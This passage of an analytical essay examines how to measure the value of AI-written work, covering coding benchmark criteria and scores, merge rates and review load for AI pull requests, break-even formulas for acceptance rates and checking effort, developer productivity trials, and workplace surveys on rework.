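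Some criteria are blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would stop a maintainer from merging the change. Others, such as readability, affect only the score. A change counts as mergeable if it meets every blocker. Software checks most of the practical requirements. For example, it runs the maintainer's tests and checks that the change doesn't touch unrelated files. It also runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on the broken program wouldn't have caught the problem. A language model judges style and design, and no maintainer looks at the finished work.

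One task is to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of that warning will go there. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed.

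With written criteria, every model is held to the same standard, which may not happen with a tired reviewer. But the criteria also make one maintainer's judgment a permanent rule, and another maintainer of the same project might have let the warnings through. Task authors check for rules that are too loose by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and for rules that are too strict by trying to fail with a good one. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria, but they don't report a test of this. METR's method would test it if maintainers reviewed a mix of passing and failing solutions without knowing which were which.

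The current version has stricter standards. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), its tasks have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. More of the criteria concern things that the request doesn't mention but a careful programmer would notice, such as a second place in the code with the same bug. These are some of the scores:

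| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2.

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 to 28 points, and SWE-2 fell behind Grok 4.7. The tasks also got larger when the criteria got stricter, so the new cutoff may not explain all of these changes.

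A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all scores the weighted share of criteria it meets. The share of changes that maintainers would merge is therefore at least as high as the 45.5% score, and probably higher. For example, a model would score 45.5% if half of its changes passed every blocker and those changes met 91% of the criteria on average.

The score also depends heavily on which tasks are included. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks of the original benchmark, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. The last two scores imply that it scored about 87% on the easiest 50.

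FrontierCode also gives a reason to doubt METR's human baseline. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Audits often found subtle flaws in the merged versions, including a security vulnerability. So METR's maintainers may have been right to reject some of the human changes that their projects had accepted.

### What a merge rate measures

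As described earlier, average merge rates for AI agents in real projects range from 45% to 83%. These rates are higher than the 39% of test-passing changes that METR's maintainers accepted, even though maintainers in real projects have to keep working with the code they merge.

One reason is that people can repair a change before merging it. Qi and colleagues cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that projects merged most pull requests from Claude Code, but nearly half only after human revision. A merge rate therefore has a more lenient cutoff than the MIT survey's acceptance rate, which counts only work usable without edits.

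Another reason is selection, because people tend to submit only what they expect to pass. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 40 are good, and maintainers merge exactly the good ones. A programmer who submits all 100 has a merge rate of 40%, while one who first throws out 50 of the bad ones has a merge rate of 80%. People also choose which tasks to give to an agent. Selection makes it hard to compare merge rates for two agents. If one agent opens a pull request as soon as it finishes and the other waits for its user's approval, the second will look better even if its code is no better.

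Maintainers' decisions also depend on who submitted the change. Qi and colleagues found that projects merged 57% of the AI agents' performance fixes they had decided on. The rate was 33% in projects that had rarely merged other AI changes and 84% in those that usually had. Fixes that came with tests were merged no more often than others, and 61% of the rejections had no stated reason. It is sensible for a busy maintainer to trust an agent with a good record, but the merge rate then partly measures the agent's reputation.

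In one example, the Devin agent submitted a fix for the scheduling software Cal.com and claimed that it cut the time for a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. Within three minutes, a maintainer suggested a stricter limit for the accompanying speed test. Another maintainer approved the fix, and it was merged into the project 1.1 hours after Devin submitted it, though nobody reported measuring the speed again.

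Merged fixes still seem more likely to work than rejected ones. Of the 30 merged fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran, 18 delivered the promised improvement, compared with 6 of the 23 rejected fixes that ran. The researchers chose and tested the two groups differently, so the size of the difference isn't reliable. Of the 30 merged fixes, 14 changed the program's behaviour for inputs that no test covered, which is a serious fault in a change meant only to make software faster.

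A merge often doesn't show that a person looked at the change. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Reviews can be thorough when they do happen. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. An average merge rate combines decisions made after careful review with decisions made without an explicit review.

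### What happened when output doubled

Companies have better records than most open-source projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

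Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI, but they warn that the exact size is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use it. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the rise.

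The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call a slight decline. It is small compared with the growth in volume, but the share of pull requests the company didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. If these rates apply to the same periods as the volumes, unmerged pull requests rose from about two per developer per month to between six and seven.

The share of pull requests that undo earlier work declined slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since the company would have had to undo much more broken code, but it is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. The measure is the share of all pull requests that are reversals, not the share of AI changes that were later reversed. When new work grows quickly, reversals of older work become a smaller share of the total even if each change is as likely to fail as before.

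Programmers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. At the AI usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, while all pull requests had grown 1.8-fold. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. This finding makes it less likely that many of the changes needed quick repairs, but the measure would miss faults that surface later or that a colleague fixes.

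### Standards that change with volume

An 85% merge rate in 2026 isn't quite comparable to a 91% rate in 2025, because reviewing changed in between. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written human comment on the code fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

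If reviewers look less closely, more faulty work gets through and the merge rate goes up, even if the work is no better. The company's merge rate fell anyway, so under the old standards it might have fallen further. But automated reviewers may catch faults that people used to miss, which would make the new standards stricter in some respects. The merge rate alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

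*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows the same thing happening at 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use throughout the period, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with it. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Reviewers may be reading less carefully, or the changes may be getting longer. If a pull request grows from 35 lines to 61, as the median did at the company that He and colleagues studied, the same number of comments gives 57% as many per line.

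METR expects maintainers' standards to shift as AI writes and reviews more code. A trial repeated in 2028 could therefore have a higher acceptance rate partly because their standards had loosened. Including the same 47 human-written changes each time would help detect this. If maintainers accepted 80% of them instead of 68%, that would probably mean they had become more lenient.

There is also a case for more lenient standards. The two ways of printing a warning produce the same text, and if the project never changes the function, the clumsy version does no harm and nobody undoes it. A low rate of reversals can't show whether maintainers are right to reject such code, because they fear extra work for whoever edits the program years later. The evidence on whether AI-written code creates that extra work is mixed. He and colleagues cite studies that found growing complexity and technical debt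 in AI-written code, but also a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues in which later developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI than on code written without it.

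## From accepted work to net value

An accepted report or a merged code change saves time only if getting it took less effort than doing the job without AI.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Suppose an employee spends *R* minutes writing a request and reviewing the answer. They use the answer if it is acceptable, and otherwise do the job by hand in *H* minutes. With an acceptance rate of *p*, the job takes on average

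$$T = R + (1-p)H$$

For a two-hour job with 15 minutes of prompting and review, the MIT survey's acceptance rate of 60% gives 15 + 0.4 × 120 = 63 minutes. The 27% rate at a cutoff of 9 gives about 103 minutes. Using AI saves time whenever

$$p > \frac{R}{H}$$

Here the break-even rate is 15/120, or 12.5%, so it can be worth trying a model that fails four times out of five. Short jobs require a higher success rate. A set of restaurant bills takes about five minutes by hand. If typing in the order and checking the answer takes four minutes, the model has to succeed 80% of the time to break even. If it takes six minutes, using the model wastes time even if it always succeeds.

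The rule ignores mistakes in the accepted work. If 10% of accepted answers contain a serious flaw, and each flaw takes 1,000 minutes to sort out, this adds an average of 0.6 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 60 minutes per task. The total is then 123 minutes, and the employee would have saved time by working without AI.

But people make mistakes too. If 5% of the employee's own work had equally serious flaws, doing every job by hand would take 170 minutes once those flaws are counted, while using AI would take 143. So only the additional flaws that get through with AI should count against it.

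Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an undetected flaw to get the break-even defect cost. In this example, it is 57 / 0.06 = 950 minutes if the employee's own work is flawless. AI saves time overall if an undetected flaw wastes less time than that.

Lijo, an independent researcher, applied this to the Boston Consulting Group experiment in which GPT-4 misled consultants on a business case. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. On this task, AI was worth using only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which seems unlikely once a client has acted on it.

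### GDPval's estimates of time and cost

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for GDPval. A task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, reviewing a model's deliverable takes 109 minutes, and GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes to produce one. They treat its 39% win rate as the acceptance rate, so the expected time is

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

That is 1.12 times as fast as working by hand. They also calculated what happens if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough:

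| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The break-even rate is about 113.5 / 404, or 28%. GPT-4o is far below this rate, so each further attempt loses more time. Lijo notes that OpenAI's GDPval announcement described models as roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, which is true only if nobody reviews the output. With one try and a review, GPT-5 reduces the cost of a task by a factor of 1.18.

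The speed-up of 1.12 is probably too low for GPT-5, because it is based on counting every deliverable that loses to an experienced professional's as useless. By the rough calculation earlier, about 82% of GPT-5's work was usable. At that acceptance rate, the expected time is 186 minutes and the speed-up is about 2.2. Changing the cutoff therefore raises an expert's estimated saving per task from 44 minutes to more than three and a half hours. Lijo points out that even a model that never failed couldn't raise the speed-up above 3.56, because its work would still take time to review.

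The review time is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how long experts took the first time they graded a task, including the time needed to understand someone else's request. A manager who had set the task would need less time. But the calculation leaves out the time spent writing the request, and GDPval's requests are detailed. Half an hour of writing would reduce the speed-up from 1.12 to 1.04.

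Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time spent reviewing human work, though many firms do review it. If a supervisor also spent 109 minutes reviewing each human deliverable, the speed-up would be 1.20.

The paper acknowledges that it doesn't count the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables, or just under 2% of all its deliverables, as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, about one task in 540 would end in a catastrophe. That would cancel the saving of 44 minutes per task if each catastrophe cost as much as about 400 hours of work, and a wrong diagnosis can easily cost more.

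### Answers that need editing

An employee who gets a decent draft with a weak ending rewrites the ending. The formula so far, like an acceptance rate, counts the draft as thrown away. Ratings of 4 to 6 on the MIT scale mean "useful with edits", and Mertens and colleagues count them as failures because they want to measure automation, where no person has to step in. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out much of what an employee could gain.

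If a share *e* of answers needs *E* minutes of editing, the expected time is

$$T = R + eE + (1-p-e)H$$

Suppose that 60% of answers are usable as they are, 30% need half an hour of editing and 10% are worthless. The two-hour job then takes 36 minutes on average, compared with 63 if the employee discards everything below a 7. If the employee needs superior work, rated at least 9, and can also bring the 7s and 8s up to that level in half an hour, the job takes 46 minutes instead of 103. Raising the cutoff from 7 to 9 therefore adds 40 minutes if the employee discards rejected answers, but only 10 if they can edit them.

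The half-hour figure is invented, and editing can take longer than expected when a draft reads well but has the wrong structure. The MIT survey had no question about how long the edits would take. Adding one would take little effort, and the answers would be more useful for estimating time savings than another cutoff would.

### Which cutoff is right?

Let π be the chance that an answer with a given rating contains a serious flaw, and *C* the cost of using a flawed answer. Let *b* be how much better the answer is than what the employee would have produced, measured in minutes of working time and negative if it is worse. Using the answer costs π*C* − *b* on average, and rejecting it costs *H*, so the employee should use it if

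$$\pi < \frac{H+b}{C}$$

The risk worth taking falls as the damage a flaw can do rises, and an employee who rejects a good answer wastes more time when the job takes longer by hand. Quality matters through *b*. For example, a "minimally sufficient" sales presentation might lose so much business compared with a good one that no answer rated 7 would be worth using, however accurate it is.

To see how this works, suppose that 25% of answers rated 7 contain a serious flaw, along with 10% of those rated 8 and 4% of those rated 9. With the survey's mix of ratings, that makes about 10% of all accepted answers. These flaw rates are invented, as are the costs below, which are in minutes and assume that *b* is zero, that rejected answers go in the bin and that human work is flawless:

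| | Internal memo | Client report | Legal filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time by hand | 60 | 120 | 600 |
| Prompting and review | 10 | 15 | 60 |
| Cost of a flaw | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Highest flaw rate worth accepting | 60% | 12% | 1% |
| Average cost with a cutoff of 7 | 40 | 122 | 3,828 |
| Average cost with a cutoff of 8 | 43 | 109 | 2,388 |
| Average cost with a cutoff of 9 | 55 | 113 | 1,146 |

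For the memo, a cutoff of 7 is best, because a colleague who notices a number that looks wrong can ask about it. For the client report, the best cutoff is 8. For the legal filing, the penalties and lost business from an invented precedent could amount to a thousand hours, and no cutoff on the scale is strict enough to make using AI better than drafting by hand.

A stricter cutoff also helps only if higher-rated answers have fewer flaws. If 10% of answers at every rating were flawed, raising the cutoff for the client report from 7 to 9 would increase the average time spent on the report from 123 to 130 minutes. This could happen because evaluators often miss mistakes in well-written work.

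### How much checking is worthwhile?

A law firm has a better option than a stricter cutoff, which is to look up every citation. Lijo treats checking as a search. If a flaw is there, the chance of missing it after *V* minutes is $e^{-V/\kappa}$, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The cheapest amount of checking is then

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}, \qquad q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{C-r}$$

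where *q* is the share of drafts with a flaw and *r* is the time needed to repair one. If *q* is below $q^\dagger$, checking costs more than it saves.

In the legal example, suppose it takes 20 minutes on average to find a flaw and an hour to repair it. With a cutoff of 7, it is worth spending about 114 extra minutes on each accepted draft, which leaves a flaw in roughly one in 3,000. The average time per filing falls from 3,828 minutes to about 384, well below the 600 minutes it takes by hand. This assumes that a patient reader eventually finds any flaw, which is realistic for citations but not for a leadership programme, because reading can't show whether the programme will work.

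Under this formula, as long as checking is worthwhile, the share of flawed work that gets through is $q^\dagger$, however good the model is. A better model saves checking time without making the finished work more reliable, because people check it less. Reliability improves only when the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's main example, this happens when the error rate falls below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is that low, a firm would have to check 352 drafts and find no flaws.

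People who trust a model too much look more productive than they are. In the same example, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra flaws turn this into a net loss of more than half an hour. Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers that checked financial briefs against company filings. When he told them that 3% of drafts had errors, although 30% did, they checked nothing in 29 of 40 cases and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told them the true rate, no wrong figure got through. The experiment didn't test people, but a manager who takes a 90% acceptance rate to mean 90% of answers are correct could make the same mistake.

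Real employees don't know κ or *q*. Karen Feigh, an engineering professor cited in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when something they are writing is finished. When they check someone else's work, they don't know whether it contains an error or what the error would look like, so it is hard to decide when to stop checking. The headline's claim that errors erase all the productivity gains from AI doesn't follow from her argument.

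### Does AI make developers faster?

Trials that time people with and without AI avoid most of these assumptions. In METR's trial from the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues in their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each issue. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They also misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points in AI's favour.

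The same data can be summarized in other ways. Lijo calculated that total hours rose by 24%, which differs from METR's average because long tasks count for more in a total. The times with AI were more spread out, and some were very long. He also showed that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the issues. The range is wide because developers did each issue only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

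METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. They consider the data unreliable and the true speed-up probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the problem.

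*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI. The tasks that developers held back from the experiment may have had even larger gains.

The trials compare working time more directly than the quality of the finished work. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. In the first trial, developers spent 14.9 minutes per issue on fixes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Lijo recommends a blind audit of the finished work in both conditions, which would settle whether any time saved came at the expense of quality.

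All of this concerns models that are now old. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot doesn't show how much faster people are with AI than without it. It covers only one task, but it suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

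### More code, slightly more software

Faster work is worth less if the result then has to wait for somebody else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. These are the increases for developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

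| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | 30% |

The number of lines of code grew about 17-fold, which shows how misleading it would be to measure productivity in lines.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. AI writes the code, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. If code *X* and human work *L* have equal weight (an invented simplification), the output of one stage is

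$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *X* = *L* = 1 at the start, a 180% increase in code raises output by 24%, and even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Raising output further requires speeding up the human part.

The findings are observational, and developers who adopt AI may have been about to take on more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked that both groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and did not find the same pattern when they ran the analysis on coding tools without AI. Releases also vary in size. If AI helps a team put twice as many features into each version, counting releases won't capture that gain.

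Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four online stores they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet. Software that companies write for themselves doesn't appear in these stores, so the result leaves out a large part of the industry.

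A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) suggests another reason why speed and value differ. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but creating only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. People use AI to build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data that would have taken days to build by hand but isn't worth that much time.

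### Surveys of rework and "workslop"

The person who accepts a piece of work isn't always the one affected by its faults. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) describes research on AI-generated memos, reports and emails that look polished but leave the recipient to do the real work. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 American desk workers. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took about two hours to deal with. The cost was $186 per employee per month, and $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

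The $186 and $9 million figures don't quite match. At $186 for every employee, the company would lose $22 million a year. The $9 million figure makes sense if the $186 applies only to the 40% who received workslop, in which case the average over all employees is about $74.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, makes the more basic objection that the survey asked about bad work people believed was AI-generated, but not about good AI work or the bad work they would have received anyway. A colleague who sends careless AI reports may have written careless reports before. A member of the research team partly answered this by telling AB magazine that an incident takes about 20 minutes longer than if the sender hadn't used AI, which is a sixth of the two hours. If the number of incidents would have been the same without AI, the extra cost is about $12 per employee per month. BetterUp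 also sells training meant to help companies with this problem, so it has an interest in the larger number.

Taken at face value, surveys by two other companies describe a net gain from AI even after people correct its work. The business software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. Quartz reports that 85% said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, and that they lost about 37% of the time saved to correcting and rewriting. ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’* covers a survey of 1,100 AI users by the automation company Zapier. Respondents spent four and a half hours a week on such repairs, but 92% said that AI made them more productive.

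The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* describes another survey, which found that AI saved people about 11 hours a week, but that they spent more than six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already allow for this, the net saving is less than five hours. Glean, the software company that published the survey, also reports that 69% of AI users admitted to passing on work that they hadn't reviewed, didn't fully understand or couldn't defend. The sender would count this as time saved, but the recipient may lose more time than the sender gained, and neither would see the full effect.

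These companies all sell products for the workplace, and people are bad at estimating how long a job would have taken without AI, as the developers in METR's study showed. The U.S. Census Bureau, which has no product to sell, reports smaller savings in *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Among people who had used AI at work in the past week, a quarter said they would have needed less than one more hour without it, and 31% said one to two more. These are still guesses, but they are far below 11 hours.

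### From capability to adoption

Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured what AI can do, not what firms will use it for. The two differ partly because supplying context takes time. In the survey, every task came with the facts the model needed. Suppose an employee has to spend 45 minutes collecting and writing down those facts, which they wouldn't need to do if they did the two-hour job by hand. The break-even acceptance rate then rises from 12.5% to 60/120, or 50%. The survey's 60% acceptance rate for minimally sufficient work is still above that, but its 49.7% rate for average work is just below.

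Firms also have to connect AI to their files and software, set rules for its use and train their staff. If this takes 400 hours of work and each task then saves 57 minutes, the firm breaks even after about 420 tasks. A large hotel chain might do that many in a week, while a firm with 50 such tasks a year would need more than eight years. Mertens and colleagues expect these "last-mile" costs to hold back small firms in particular. Ready-made products can spread the cost over many customers, so this obstacle should shrink.

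Liability, by contrast, doesn't shrink as the model improves. A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it no matter who drafted it, and will want to read it even if the model is nearly always right. The time spent on that review limits the savings.

Many tasks also matter only as part of a larger job. A hotel manager who gets the weekend roster from AI still has to phone the staff, deal with complaints and find a replacement when someone is ill. If AI halves the time spent on tasks that take up 30% of the week, the manager saves 15% of the week. Whether the hotel benefits depends on what the manager does with that time. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), 42% of frontline employees who regularly used AI said it saved them at least a full working day per week, but BCG found that most organisations hadn't learned to turn the time into value. BCG advises companies on how to do this,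 so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

### Too low or too high?

Acceptance rates may well understate the value of AI. They count editable drafts as failures, usually allow only one attempt, and average over tasks that a sensible employee would never give to AI. Suppose half of the two-hour jobs have an acceptance rate of 95% and the other half 25%, and each job given to AI takes an hour of prompting, context and review. Using AI for every job saves an average of 12 minutes per job. Using it only for the first half saves 27 minutes, averaged over all the jobs, but the surveyed acceptance rate would be 60% in both cases.

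People's behaviour fits this view too. METR's developers turned down paid work because they would have had to do half of it without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and the employer gets most of the benefit, but 29% is still a lot to give up for a tool that saves no time.

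Acceptance rates may overstate value because evaluators never see some of the work and delays involved. They don't gather the context, wait for the next person in the chain or deal with mistakes found later. These burdens can outweigh everything the employee saves, as in the example where one in ten accepted answers is flawed. Even real savings can add little to what an organisation produces, as the developers' 30% increase in releases suggests.

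The first case seems stronger for routine drafts that people can check and correct in minutes. A wrong figure in a memo does little harm, and most of the answers rated 5 or 6 are probably worth having. The acceptance rate is more likely to overstate the value of work that is hard to check and where mistakes do serious harm, such as a diagnosis or the design of a leadership programme. In the invented examples above, the same 60% corresponds to a saving of 20 minutes on each memo but a loss of more than 50 hours on each legal filing that nobody checks further, so a single figure for the value of accepted work across the whole economy would mean little.
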